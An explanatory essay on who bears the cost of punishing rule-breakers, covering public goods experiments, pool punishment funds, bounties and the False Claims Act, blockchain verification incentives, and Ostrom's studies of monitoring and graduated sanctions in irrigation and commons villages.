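This is close to what Mancur Olson called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it alone. With forty players, an ordinary member gains 0.8 tokens a round from Dan's reform and would have to pay 6.4 for it. If Ann has ten times as much at stake, she gains 8 tokens a round and recovers her payment in one round. The other 38 players benefit without paying, but Dan is still fined.

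Every member of a group in a volunteer's dilemma would gain by acting alone, so any one of them is enough to make the group privileged by Olson's definition. Having several such members causes a problem, because a group with one willing enforcer is better off than a group with ten who are equally willing but can't tell whose turn it is. Where no single member gains enough to act alone, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a small subgroup often would, but its members then have a collective action problem of their own.

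### Getting something back

Ann's stake in Dan's reform is one reason why punishing might repay her. The biologist Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, argues that it is a larger reason than most of the literature admits. He assumes that Dan contributes one more token for every fine large enough to cancel his gain from keeping it. If $r$ is again the fine that 1 token buys and $m$ each player's return from a contributed token, a punisher gets back, for each token she spends,

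$$\frac{r\,m}{1-m}.$$

This is the inverse of the number of rounds a lone punisher needs to break even, so it is 2 tokens in the four-player game and an eighth of a token with forty players. In a common laboratory set-up with three players, a doubled pot and fines of 3, it is 6 tokens.

Roberts concludes that many repeated experiments involve no second-order dilemma, because punishers can expect to profit. He adds that even an evenly matched feud, in which each side loses 1 token, would still return 2 in the three-player set-up. In the four-player game it would return only two-thirds of a token, so the first result depends heavily on the generous pot. And once one fine is enough to reform Dan, Ann would again prefer Ben to impose it. Roberts finds that punishers and non-punishers then coexist. With a return of 3, two-thirds of people punish, which matches the volunteer's dilemma formula for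 two players.

None of this explains why people fine strangers or impose fines in a last round. Roberts argues that our anger evolved in groups whose members kept meeting, where it benefited the punisher on average. Max Krasnow, Andrew Delton, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby (2016) tested a related idea in *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*. Onlookers who knew how an offender would treat them based their punishment on that. Those who didn't know inferred it from how he had treated somebody else, and punished accordingly. People seem to consider whether the offender might mistreat them next. If so, bystanders should be quicker to punish offenders who might hurt them than offenders who can't.

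Punishing may also improve the punisher's reputation. Pat Barclay (2006), in *Reputational Benefits for Altruistic Punishment*, found that participants rated people who had punished free riders as more trustworthy and more worthy of respect than people who hadn't, and in some conditions entrusted them with more money. Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Paul Bloom and David Rand (2016), in *Third-Party Punishment as a Costly Signal of Trustworthiness*, had one participant decide whether to punish a stranger's selfishness, and a second decide how much money to entrust to the first. Punishers were entrusted with more money, and they were in fact more trustworthy, because they returned more of it. But when the first participants could also show their trustworthiness by helping someone, they punished less, and the second participants gave less weight to whether they had punished.

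Only the punisher gets this kind of return, so Ben and Carol can't free ride on it, but it isn't dependable. Kiyonari and Barclay's participants did not think better of punishers, and German bystanders did not reward them. The findings may be compatible, since people can think it safe to lend someone money without liking her or wanting to reward her. A punisher also gains a reputation only if others know what she did, and Dan may be one of them. The Zurich experiments kept Ann anonymous, which protected her from revenge but would also have kept anyone from admiring her.

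### Bounties

A government can pay people to enforce its rules. Gary Becker and George Stigler argued for this in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) because they were worried about corruption. If an official on a fixed salary catches an offender facing a fine of 1,000, she can take a bribe of 500 instead, which leaves both of them better off. If whoever catches the offender keeps the fine, she has no reason to accept a smaller bribe. Becker and Stigler proposed letting private firms compete for such fines.

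A bounty can also discourage people from waiting for somebody else to report. If only the first person to report gets paid, those who wait lose the money, so each person tries to report first.

William Landes and Richard Posner (1975) replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that too many people would race to catch violators. Suppose a violation does 100 worth of harm. A public agency can catch half the violators and fine them 200, or catch a tenth and fine them 1,000. The average penalty per violation is 100 either way, and the second policy needs far fewer inspectors. But if the fine goes to the catcher, a fine of 1,000 attracts many hunters. If they catch half the violators, the average penalty rises to 500, five times the harm. Because the fine is both the hunter's reward and the violator's penalty, lowering it to attract fewer hunters also weakens the penalty for each violator they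 catch. Hunters also have no reason to overlook a trivial breach, as a sensible official would.

People who are rewarded for catching offenders may manufacture offenses. In 1754 Joseph Cox, a high constable in Kent, exposed Stephen Macdaniel's gang, which had lured people into robberies or framed them to collect the statutory reward of 40 pounds a head.

The US False Claims Act, which dates from 1863, shows how a legislature can let private enforcers compete while limiting what they can do. Anyone who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government can sue on the government's behalf. The company owes three times the damage plus penalties. The whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of what the government recovers if it takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. Because the whistleblower gets only a share, the law can set a high fine without offering an equally high reward. Only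 the first to file can bring a given claim, and the Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss a suit it considers misguided.

The department reported settlements and judgments of more than 6.8 billion dollars for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, along with 1,297 new whistleblower suits. Both were records. (The total includes judgments open to appeal, so it overstates the money actually in hand.)

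These sums don't tell us whether the bounty brought people forward who would otherwise have kept quiet. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), has better evidence. In health care, which constantly bills the government and so falls under the act, employees exposed 41% of the large frauds in the study, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. It is more impressive because whistleblowers often suffer for coming forward. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, he or she reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities.

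Enforcers who live on fines, as some village guards do, also lose their income if they deter everybody. A. Mitchell Polinsky pointed out in 1980 that private enforcement can therefore be too weak as well as too strong, because a firm will stop when fines no longer cover its expenses, whereas a public agency can continue at a loss.

### The verifier's dilemma

Computer scientists encountered Polinsky's problem when they designed systems in which machines check one another. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no central operator. *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (Loi Luu, Jason Teutsch, Raghav Kulkarni and Prateek Saxena, 2015) studied the kind in which computers called miners race to add the next block of transactions and earn a reward. The other miners are supposed to check the winner's block before building on it, but they aren't paid for checking,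 and doing so makes them start the next race late. Luu and colleagues called this the verifier's dilemma and proposed limiting how much work a block may require others to check, so that skipping the check gains a miner very little.

In July 2015 a Bitcoin miner produced an invalid block, and other miners who had stopped checking blocks properly built five more on top of it before the mistake was discovered. They lost the rewards for that work.

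Paying for checks doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose checking a result costs 1 and catching a cheat pays 100. A checker who expects a fraction $x$ of results to be false earns $100x$ per check on average, so checking pays only if $x$ is above 1%. Below that, checkers stop and cheating becomes safe again. Cheating therefore tends to stay around 1% instead of disappearing. Adding checkers makes the problem worse. If ten of them share the reward, each expects a tenth of it, so checking pays only if more than 10% of results are false.

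One remedy is to require a deposit from everyone who submits a result, which they forfeit if somebody proves it false. But a bigger deposit need not reduce cheating. Suppose a successful cheat gains 50. With a deposit of 1,000, cheating is unprofitable if checkers check more than about 5% of results, and with a deposit of 10,000 they need to check only 0.5%. If the reward for proving a result false stays at 100, checkers respond to the bigger deposit by checking less often, and the cheating rate at which checking becomes profitable is still 1%.

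That rate depends on the challenge reward. If a successful challenger receives half of the 10,000 deposit, checking pays as long as more than one result in 5,000 is false. Designers usually destroy part of the deposit instead of giving it all to the challenger, because a cheat who feared discovery could otherwise challenge himself under another name and get his money back.

Planting errors can make checking pay even when no one cheats. If the operator deliberately falsifies 2% of results and pays 100 for each one found, a check that costs 1 earns 2 on average. Checkers mustn't be able to tell the planted errors from the real ones, and someone has to fund the prizes. Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner built this into their 2017 design for a system called TrueBit, which occasionally instructs a computer to submit a wrong answer and pays a jackpot to whoever notices. Airports similarly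 insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert for something they rarely see.

The large networks that now process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain rely mostly on deposits. Arbitrum and Optimism accept a result unless somebody disputes it within about a week. Both parties to a dispute put up money, and the procedure narrows their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which Ethereum then carries out itself. Optimism opened these challenges to the public in 2024 and Arbitrum in 2025. One honest challenger is enough, which makes this a volunteer's dilemma with very large stakes. Exchanges and other firms with a lot of money on a network have reason to check results even without a bounty, because a false result could cost them far more than a check does. This puts them in much the same position as the dominant member of Olson's privileged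 group.

Other networks reduce the work of checking by attaching to each batch of transactions a mathematical proof that the batch is correct. The proof takes a lot of computing to produce but very little to verify. Ethereum checks it before accepting the batch, so nobody has to volunteer to check the transactions.

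## Shared funds and appointed punishers

In most of the games so far, Ann decides whether to pay only after Dan has broken the rule, so non-punishers can multiply unnoticed as long as he behaves. In pool punishment, members pay in advance into a shared fund, which penalizes anyone who then breaks the rule. Anyone who hasn't paid is visible even when everybody follows the rule, and the fund can fine her too.

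Toshio Yamagishi's 1986 experiment included a shared punishment fund, a decade before Fehr and Gächter's sessions in Zurich. Members of four-person groups in Japan could give money to a joint project and to the fund, and whoever gave least to the project lost an amount that depended on the size of the fund. People paid into the fund even though nobody fined those who didn't, and they gave more to the project when large fines were possible. People who had little trust in others gave the most to the fund, apparently because they saw no hope of cooperation without it.

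Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 groups of Americans, who were more trusting than the Japanese and cooperated more when there was no fund. He had also predicted that the two countries would differ in how much people paid into the fund, but they did not.

### Five strategies and two kinds of fine

Some people will pay for a fund voluntarily. In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) asked whether voluntary payment could last among people who copy whoever is doing best. They started from Hauert and colleagues' model, in which people can stay out of the project, and added pool punishers as a fifth strategy.

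Groups again have up to five participants, and loners still earn 1 by staying out. But the other participants now split each tripled contribution, and the contributor gets none of it back. Peer punishers pay 0.7 per defector in the group to fine each one 0.7. Pool punishers contribute and also pay 0.7 into the fund before they know whether anyone will defect. Each defector then loses 0.7 for every pool punisher in the group.

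The table shows what happens when four punishers of the same kind meet a fifth player who is not a punisher.

| Fifth player | Type of punishment | Fifth player's payoff | Each punisher's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain contributor | Peer punishment | 2 | 2 |
| Plain contributor | Fund that fines only defectors | 2 | 1.3 |
| Plain contributor | Fund that also fines non-payers | −0.8 | 1.3 |
| Defector | Any of the three | 0.2 | 0.55 |

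All three arrangements deal equally well with a lone defector, but they differ in how they treat a contributor who leaves the punishing to others. Under peer punishment, she does exactly as well as the punishers, and her strategy can spread by chance. If the fund fines only defectors, she does better than the people who pay into it, and her strategy spreads quickly. If the fund also fines people who don't pay into it, she does far worse than those who do.

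In the long run, when players always copy the better-off and very rarely try something new, pool punishers average only 14% of the population if their fund fines only defectors. Plain contributors, defectors and loners average 29% each. If the fund also fines non-payers, practically everyone becomes a pool punisher. Without a competing fund, peer punishers reach 94%, whether or not they also fine plain contributors. When both kinds of punisher are available, peer punishers win unless non-payers are fined, in which case pool punishers win.

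It isn't obvious why this should stop the regress, since someone still has to punish the non-payers. But under peer punishment, fining Ben for letting Dan off is a separate act with a separate fee, which Carol can skip. With a fund, the payment that covers fining Dan also covers fining Ben. Carol can't support one and withhold her money from the other, and if she withholds it from both, the fund fines her. Axelrod had to assume such a link in his metanorms game, but a fund can simply adopt it as a rule. (The model does take for granted that the fund follows its rules and collects the fines.)

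Members of a fund owe the fee even when nobody defects, so in a group of five, pool punishers earn 1.3 each, while peer punishers earn 2. Sigmund and colleagues sum this up as "efficiency is traded for stability". The fee also limits where a fund can become established. If people could earn 1.5 by staying out, they would still gain by joining a project with peer punishers, but not one with pool punishers.

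The fund also does not help a population of defectors when participation is compulsory. A lone pool punisher among four defectors ends with −1.7, while each defector ends with 0.05. As before, punishers can start to spread only if people can stay out. The model also has no fund for fining contributors, so Rand and Nowak's objection about antisocial punishment applies here too.

### Paying when there is a fine for not paying

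In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (2012), Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski tested these predictions with 100 volunteers in groups of five. Each player could take a safe 40 cents or join a project and choose whether to contribute 50 cents to it. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 3.1 and divided them among all who had joined. Paying into the fund, called "the police" in the experiment, cost 50 cents however many people defected, and each defector lost 1 euro for every player who had paid. Fining defectors individually cost 50 cents per defector, and players did so only after seeing the contributions. Contributors who did not punish could not be fined in the first ten of the main game's 25 rounds, but faced the same fine as defectors in the last fifteen.

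Six groups could punish only individually, and the new fine made little difference to them. Six others had only the fund, which they seldom paid into in the first ten rounds but mostly did afterwards. Defection fell, but average earnings also fell by about a third, because players lost more to the fund than they gained from the extra cooperation.

The other eight groups could use both methods. In their last ten rounds, a majority of the group paid into the fund 87.5% of the time, and there was no round in which three of the five members fined anyone individually.

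The word "prefer" in the title is too strong. If three others have paid, a player who keeps her 50 cents loses 3 euros. She would pay regardless of what she thought of the police, and the experimenters, not the players, had decided to fine her for not paying. Before they introduced that fine, players with both options used the fund only slightly more than individual fines. The experiment is good evidence that people comply with such a rule, but it doesn't show whether they would adopt it.

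In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) put 238 first-year students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14. Before each of 50 rounds, every student could join a project with no punishment, one with peer punishment or one with a punishment fund, or stay out. Each received 3 units a round and could contribute one, which the experimenters tripled and divided among the others in the same project. Paying into the fund cost half a unit, as did fining one defector in the peer-punishment project. In nine groups the fund fined only defectors, and in the other nine it also fined contributors who hadn't paid into it.

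| | Fund fines only defectors | Fund also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the fund, first round | 31% | 36% |
| Chose the fund, last round | 19% | 63% |
| Chose peer punishment, last round | 48% | 33% |
| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Decisions to contribute, all rounds | 48.9% | 88.2% |

The students started with similar expectations in both versions but learned different lessons. They paid into the weaker fund in only 54 of 1,149 decisions and into the stronger one in 3,155 of 3,174.

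The fund was very costly in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, but here students who chose it earned almost as much as those who chose peer punishment. In the groups whose fund fined non-payers, the two averaged 4.46 and 4.49 units a round. With perfect cooperation, they would have earned 4.5 and 5. Peer punishment lost nearly all of that advantage because some players free rode and others paid to fine them. Students who imposed fines averaged 3.78 units, while contributors who did not averaged 4.77.

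Zhang and colleagues did not let anyone retaliate, which probably makes peer punishment look better in this comparison than it should. They also ruled out corrupt authorities, which does the same for the fund.

Standing institutions have not done as well in every experiment. In *State or Nature?*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran found that groups liked an effective formal system of sanctions when it was free, but that when it had even a modest cost, informal fines were often more popular and left people better off.

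### Voting to fine non-payers

Zhang and colleagues' students could choose the fund or avoid it, but they had no say in whether it fined people who didn't pay into it. It is harder to explain why anyone would want such fines, since Kiyonari and Barclay's participants would not punish people who had failed to punish, or even think worse of them.

Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, gave the choice to 125 students in Kiel. The students played in groups of five, with the same contributions and returns as in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, but those who paid for the authority now split its cost, which the researchers called a tax. One payer was enough to establish the authority, and players learned whether anyone had paid before deciding whether to contribute. The fine was 1 euro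 for each offense.

If there is no fine for evading the tax, paying it is a volunteer's dilemma. Hilbe and colleagues calculated that selfish players would each pay 25.6% of the time. In about 23% of rounds, none of the five would pay the tax and nobody would contribute. Each player would earn 73 cents a round on average, compared with 90 when everyone pays the tax and contributes.

After some practice, the groups played five rounds under each rule. Without a fine for tax evasion, 61.4% of players contributed and average earnings were 63 cents. With the fine, 96.5% contributed and average earnings were 86 cents.

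The same fine raised earnings in Hilbe and colleagues' game and lowered them in Traulsen and colleagues' earlier one, most likely because the price of the authority differed. Five taxpayers paid 15 cents each in Hilbe's game but 50 cents each in Traulsen's, where additional taxpayers made the fines heavier without reducing what the others paid. Real enforcement is often closer to Hilbe's version. A village needs one guard whether four or forty households pay him, so each household's share shrinks as more of them pay. The loss of efficiency therefore comes from the price of enforcement rather than from pool punishment itself, though a small group that needs an expensive enforcer will still incur it.

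The groups then chose a rule for the final 15 rounds. In 15 groups, the players voted by secret ballot, and the majority's choice bound everyone for the rest of the game. Twelve of these groups voted to fine tax evaders. In the other ten groups, each player chose a rule every round and played only with those who had made the same choice. At first, at least half the members chose the stricter rule in only two of these ten groups, although all ten had earned more under it in the practice rounds.

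The second set of groups did learn, as the share of players under the stricter rule rose from 19.6% in the first five rounds to 54.8% in the last five. But over the whole period these groups earned 64 cents a round, compared with 86 cents for the groups that voted.

In questionnaires, players who could move freely said they had hoped everybody would eventually play fair without an authority. Among the groups that voted, only one of 25 cooperated throughout without anyone paying the tax.

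Voting may have helped because the decision was final, which gave people a reason to think ahead, or because it bound the others too. When Ann moves to a stricter community, she has to pay and Ben can stay where he is. When she votes for the stricter rule, she pays only if her side wins, and then Ben has to pay as well. The experiment changed both things at once, so their effects can't be separated. Either would explain how people who won't punish Ben themselves can still vote for an authority that will.

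### When the fund runs short

In both of these game designs, one payment can be enough to fine every offender in the group. Real enforcers have limited money, so they have to decide whom to pursue. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, studied this with groups of four who played 15 rounds with the same endowment and multiplier as Ann, Ben, Carol and Dan. Each player also received 9 tokens a round that she could keep or pay into a fund. The fund fined the worst offender as much as it could, then the next, until its money ran out.

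Suppose Ann and Ben each contribute fully to the pot and pay 9 tokens into the fund. Dan pays his 9 tokens into the fund but contributes nothing to the pot, while Carol contributes fully to the pot but pays nothing into the fund. The fund has 27 tokens, and each removes one token from an offender. Dan has 44 tokens and Carol has 33.

If the fund punishes free riders first, it spends all 27 on Dan. Carol keeps her 33 and has no reason to pay next time. Ann, who has 24, may well copy her. The fund then shrinks, and soon it can't punish Dan much either.

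If the fund punishes non-payers first, Carol loses 27 tokens and Dan goes unpunished for one round. But Carol will probably pay into the fund from then on. The fund then has 36 tokens, all of which go toward punishing Dan, leaving him with 8.

The groups behaved much as this example suggests. In the first experiment, with 172 students, funds that fined non-payers first collected far more than funds that fined free riders first or fined only free riders. Contributions to the pot were high only where the fund fined non-payers first and free riders second. In a second experiment, with 116 students, the experimenters tripled whatever players paid into the fund. The order no longer mattered, since 81 tokens are enough to take everything from both Carol and Dan. A fund that fined only free riders still did badly.

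Pursuing Carol before Dan looks unjust because she has done more for the group than he has. It is reasonable only when the fund is short of money and needs her payment to deal with him.

More cooperation didn't make the groups richer, however. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributes and pays into the fund, and with 29 if nobody does either. Full contribution gains each player 12 tokens, but each pays 9 into the fund. When nobody offends, all 36 tokens in the fund go unused. Zhang and colleagues suggest returning some of the unspent money to those who paid, which none of these experiments tried. Refunds would help with money set aside for fines, but not with a guard's wages.

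Fining non-payers also doesn't explain how a fund gets its first money, because an empty fund can't fine anyone. Ozono and colleagues describe this as a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the others do. In their simplest example, four people each have one token to give or keep, and the fund fines only those who keep their token. If each token given buys a fine of one, paying is the better choice only when all three others pay, but if it buys a fine of three, two others are enough. Most players in their experiment paid, perhaps because the fund never fined anyone who paid in full, which made paying the safe choice. But the players were students in groups of four, and even Zhang and colleagues' groups had no more than 14 members.

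### Who holds the money

The funds in these experiments were computer programs that always applied their rules. Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, put a person in charge of punishment instead. Each group had five followers and a randomly chosen leader, and played 15 rounds. A follower could contribute 100 tokens, which the experimenters doubled and divided among the five followers, and could also give 20 tokens to the leader. The leader saw what each follower had done. She could then take 40 tokens from a follower for every 20 she spent, and she kept whatever she did not spend.

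The leader got nothing from the joint project. A free rider gained 60 tokens by withholding his contribution, and because the leader could spend only in steps of 20, she had to spend 40 to cancel that gain. If he then began to contribute, the benefit went to the followers. A follower who withheld his 20 tokens of support for the leader gained only 20. One fine cost her 20 tokens and more than cancelled that gain, and she recovered the money if he paid her in the next round. A selfish leader should therefore have fined followers who didn't pay her and ignored free riding on the joint project, unless she thought that followers would pay her more out of gratitude for policing it.

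Some leaders came close to doing this. Of the 27 who depended on their followers' support, ten fined both followers who hadn't supported them and followers who hadn't contributed. Five fined only non-supporters, seven fined only non-contributors, three fined only followers who had done neither, and two sometimes fined followers who had done both. Contributions, support and the followers' own earnings were all higher under the ten leaders who fined both groups than under those who fined only non-supporters or only non-contributors.

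The seven punishers who fined only free riders soon lacked the money to punish anyone properly, because their followers had no need to support them. These seven still seem the most public-spirited of the punishers.

The five leaders who looked after only themselves earned about as much as the ten who fined both, with no significant difference between them. They earned on average 42.8 tokens a round more than their followers, compared with a gap of 5.2 tokens where the leader fined both. So self-interest doesn't reliably lead a leader to choose the policy that is best for the group.

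The differences between types of leader also need caution, because Ozono and colleagues sorted the leaders after the experiment. A leader whose followers gave her nothing had 20 tokens to spend each round, enough for a single fine, so she had fewer chances to be classed as fining both kinds of offender. Low support may have led to narrow punishment, rather than narrow punishment leading to low support.

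The evidence is clearer that paying the leader matters. The experimenters gave another 18 leaders 120 tokens a round, as much as a fully supported leader could have, regardless of what their followers did. These leaders punished less, and none of their groups contributed more than 80% of the maximum on average, while eight of the 27 other groups did. A guaranteed budget prevents underfunding but gives a selfish leader no reason to spend any of it, since she pays for every fine she imposes.

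The computerized funds of 2017 had a similar weakness. In one version of the first experiment, the fund fined only players who did not pay into it. It collected about as much as the version that fined non-payers and then free riders, but players contributed little to the pot and ended up poorer than groups whose fund fined free riders first. Anyone entitled to the unspent money would have had no financial reason to prefer the more useful rule.

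Followers in the leader experiment could not dismiss their leader or move to another group. Elections might help. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman found in 2011 that Ugandan farmers contributed more under a monitor they had elected than under one chosen by lot. This shows that people respond better to an authority they regard as legitimate, but not that the prospect of losing office keeps a greedy one honest. Hilbe and colleagues' experiment did not test that either, because the students voted on a rule that a computer carried out.

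Ozono and colleagues expect the danger to grow with the leader's power, though they have not tested this. If each token bought a larger fine, she could frighten her followers into paying without earning their goodwill, and would have less reason to punish free riders. If the researchers are right, a group that strengthens its punisher to deal with a powerful rule-breaker also makes it easier for her to live off the members who obey.

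## Monitoring and graduated sanctions in shared resources

The leaders in Ozono and colleagues' experiment held office for 15 rounds, whereas some villages have policed a pasture, a forest or an irrigation canal for centuries, using officials who were also neighbors. Economists call shared resources like these common-pool resources because it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is no longer available to the others.

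In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Ostrom (1990) asked how such villages make and enforce their own rules when theory predicted that they wouldn't. She quoted Jon Elster, who had asked why a selfish worker would ostracize a colleague for refusing to join the union. Without monitoring, nobody can trust a promise to keep the rules, so there is little point in drawing them up. Yet Ostrom studied cases between 100 and more than 1,000 years old in which the users drew up rules and enforced them.

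She used these cases to derive eight "design principles" that lasting institutions seemed to share. Under the fourth, those who monitor the resource and its users are either users themselves or accountable to the users. Under the fifth, users or officials accountable to them are likely to impose graduated sanctions on rule-breakers, depending on the seriousness and context of the offense. Ostrom called the list speculative and did not claim that a group needs all eight.

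### Who watches, and what they get for it

| Place | Who watches | What the watcher gets | Small or first offense | Serious or repeated offense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castellón, Spain, 15th century | Hired guards and other farmers | A third of the fine | A few pennies at most | More, up to a high legal limit |
| Japanese mountain villages | Mounted "detectives", or any villager | Cash and sake, prestige | Cash and sake, loss of the harvest | Heavy fines, ostracism, banishment |
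| Törbel, Switzerland | A village official | Half the fine | A substantial fine | No separate scale recorded |
| Irrigation societies, Philippines | Work teams side by side | A fair share of the labor | A fine for a missed day | Expulsion, loss of land |

The farmers around Valencia take water from a canal in a fixed order. Each takes as much as his crops need, and then the next opens his gate. A farmer who isn't there when the water arrives has to wait for the next rotation, so as his turn approaches he works close to the canal, where he can see what the farmers ahead of him are doing. Watching them takes almost no extra effort because he would be there anyway.

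Farther south, in Murcia and Orihuela, each farmer has a fixed period of time instead. A farmer who keeps his gate open for an extra hour takes that hour from the next farmer, who is standing nearby, so there is little doubt about who should object. If the loss were spread evenly over 39 others, each would lose about a minute and a half, which is probably too little to start a quarrel. The rotation resembles the blocked escalator in Athens more than the dropped litter because the harm falls on one person.

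The Valencian farmers also pay guards, called ditch-riders, to patrol the canals. The ditch-riders work for an elected official, the syndic, who must farm land on the same canal and can lose his post if he distributes water unfairly. Anyone with a complaint against a neighbor, a ditch-rider or the syndic can bring it to a water court that meets every Thursday outside the cathedral. The judges hear cases without lawyers and decide at once in front of a crowd.

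Records of fines survive from Castellón, which had a similar system. They list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, more than one a day. Guards brought roughly two-thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest. The accuser received a third of the fine and the syndic received the remainder, but fines were only a few pennies, so the accuser's share can't have been much of an inducement. Guards had wages and a job to keep, while farmers presumably accused their neighbors mostly because they wanted the water.

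Accusations between neighbors seem to have started at least one feud. In 1486 a man accused others of theft five times and was himself accused 13 times, and ten of these 18 incidents involved the same two families. But the historian Thomas Glick, whose work Ostrom used, found such cases extremely rare.

Ostrom estimated how often the farmers stole water. About 1,000 irrigators each had perhaps 25 chances a year to do so, or 25,000 in all, and the books record about 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three out of four thefts, the true rate would have been only about 3%, although stolen water could save a whole season's crop.

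Margaret McKean studied the Japanese villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, where the mountain was closed for most of the year. Anyone on it out of season was breaking the rules, so the detectives did not have to work out how much that person had taken. In most villages, detectives patrolled daily on horseback, in pairs. Some villages considered this one of the most prestigious jobs for a young man. Others made every eligible man take a turn, which shared the burden and made it clear whose job it was to enforce the rules.

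The detectives could demand cash and sake from an occasional offender and keep both. The village confiscated his harvest, and he had to pay it a fine to get back his tools and his horse. Violations rose just before the mountain opened, when people grew impatient, and the detectives were then well supplied with sake. (Like any bounty, this gives the watcher some reason to be glad of offenses, but a village could easily replace a detective who was too fond of them.)

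Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, has a rule from 1517 that villagers may not send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. An official fines those who exceed their quota and keeps half the money. His job is easy because someone already has to count the cows on their way up to work out each family's share of the cheese. For firewood and timber, a forester marks the trees, and teams of households cut them and pile the logs into roughly equal stacks. Because a lottery decides who gets which stack, no household gains by making one bigger than the others.

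The Philippine societies, called *zanjeras*, mostly have to monitor labor. In one federation of nine, the river destroys the brush dam at least once in most years, and members worked an average of 39 days in 1980 on their joint projects and other obligations. The teams work on adjacent sections of the dam, so they can see who is falling behind. About 94% of members turned up when they had to. Some societies also compensate their officials with the use of plots at the far end of the canal, where water arrives last, so an official who lets people upstream take too much will have no water for his own field.

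In all these places, the rules themselves keep the burden of enforcement small. Theorists usually take the burden of punishing as given and ask who will bear it. The villagers Ostrom studied could change that burden, and over several centuries they seem to have found many ways to reduce it.

### What a watcher learns

Even easy monitoring takes some effort, and a selfish villager would prefer others to do it. Ostrom also argues that villagers who monitor benefit personally from the information they gain.

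FAO's *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems* asks why villages need sanctions if people who expect to keep dealing with each other could cooperate simply by refusing to cooperate with those who don't. Ostrom objects that the repeated-game models behind this idea assume everyone can see, without effort, what everyone else has done. Many also assume that a single violation ends cooperation forever. In practice, irrigators have to go and check what others have done, and a shared canal would not last long if farmers gave up on it after the first theft.

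Elinor Ostrom argues that users promise to follow the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as most of the others do too. The idea comes from Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers, who pay fairly willingly when they believe that others are paying, though the state can coerce them if they don't. Because their promise is conditional, users want to know whether the others are keeping it. Even when they patrol and catch nobody, they learn that the others aren't taking advantage of them.

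The four-player game gives a rough idea of what monitoring is worth to the person who does it. Suppose Ann will stop contributing if she learns that the others have stopped, which would save her 12 tokens a round, and she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that they have. Finding out saves her 3 tokens on average, so it is worth doing if it costs her 1. Ben can share this benefit only if Ann tells him what she saw and he believes her.

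But the value of looking falls as she grows more confident. If she thinks there is only a 5% chance that the others have stopped, finding out saves her 0.6 of a token, so she will stay at home. Monitoring for this reason would therefore rise and fall, much as it does in the verifier's dilemma. A model by Ostrom and Franz Weissing also has no single outcome. How much irrigators steal and how much they watch depends on their number, the cost of watching, the gain from stealing, the fine and the reward for catching a thief. This may be why villages that could rely on farmers to watch one another often paid guards as well.

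### Why penalties start small

A fine of a few pennies cannot have deterred a farmer whose crop was dying, so if small fines help, they must do so in some other way.

One advantage of graduated sanctions is that they allow for mistakes. In a village where nearly everyone obeys the rules, a person caught for the first time probably obeys them most of the time too, and forgot or was desperate. Ostrom argues that a heavy fine would make him resentful and less willing to follow the rules later. The person who imposes the fine may also be caught breaking a rule one day.

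A small fine is also easier to impose. In the four-player game, if Dan fines Ann back by the same amount, a fine of 12 costs her 16 tokens in total, but a fine of 3 costs her only 4. He is probably also less likely to retaliate against a small fine. This must matter a good deal to a guard who lives among the people he fines, and Ostrom thinks the low fines in Spain kept the guards from seriously antagonizing the farmers.

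An offender who is caught also learns that someone is watching. This warns him, but it also reassures him, because guards who noticed him will probably notice others who steal his water. Ostrom estimated that about a third of Castellón's irrigators encountered a guard in a year, and nearly all the others must have heard about these encounters.

The records of fines show that heavy fines were unnecessary there, but they can't show that small fines caused the high rate of obedience. The farmers may have obeyed because they valued their reputations or because they knew that heavier penalties were available. In that case, they would have done the same if the fines had been twice as large.

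Penalties have to rise because a small fixed fine would not stop a determined thief. The title of Iwasa and Lee's 2013 paper states their model's main result: *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*. To see why differences between people matter, suppose a village catches nine people a year who have made a mistake, and a fine of 2 is enough to remind each of them. The village also has one poacher who gains 30 each time and will stop only if he expects a larger fine.

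A fixed fine of 2 does not deter the poacher. A fixed fine of 32 does, but it also takes a total of 288 from the nine others, who would have behaved anyway. At the usual rate of 1 spent for every 3 fined, imposing those fines on the nine costs the village 96. If the fine is 2 for a first offense and 32 after that, the poacher offends once and then stops. The village suffers one extra offense, but imposing the fines costs it less than 7. A fixed fine would be enough if all ten villagers were honest or all ten were poachers.

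Castellón's irrigators do seem to have differed in this way. If guards had been equally likely to catch each of the 1,000, about 80% of the people fined in a year would have been fined only once. The actual figure was two-thirds, and about 4% were involved in more than five cases, which would almost never happen by chance. (Some of them may simply have had more land, or land in a more tempting place.)

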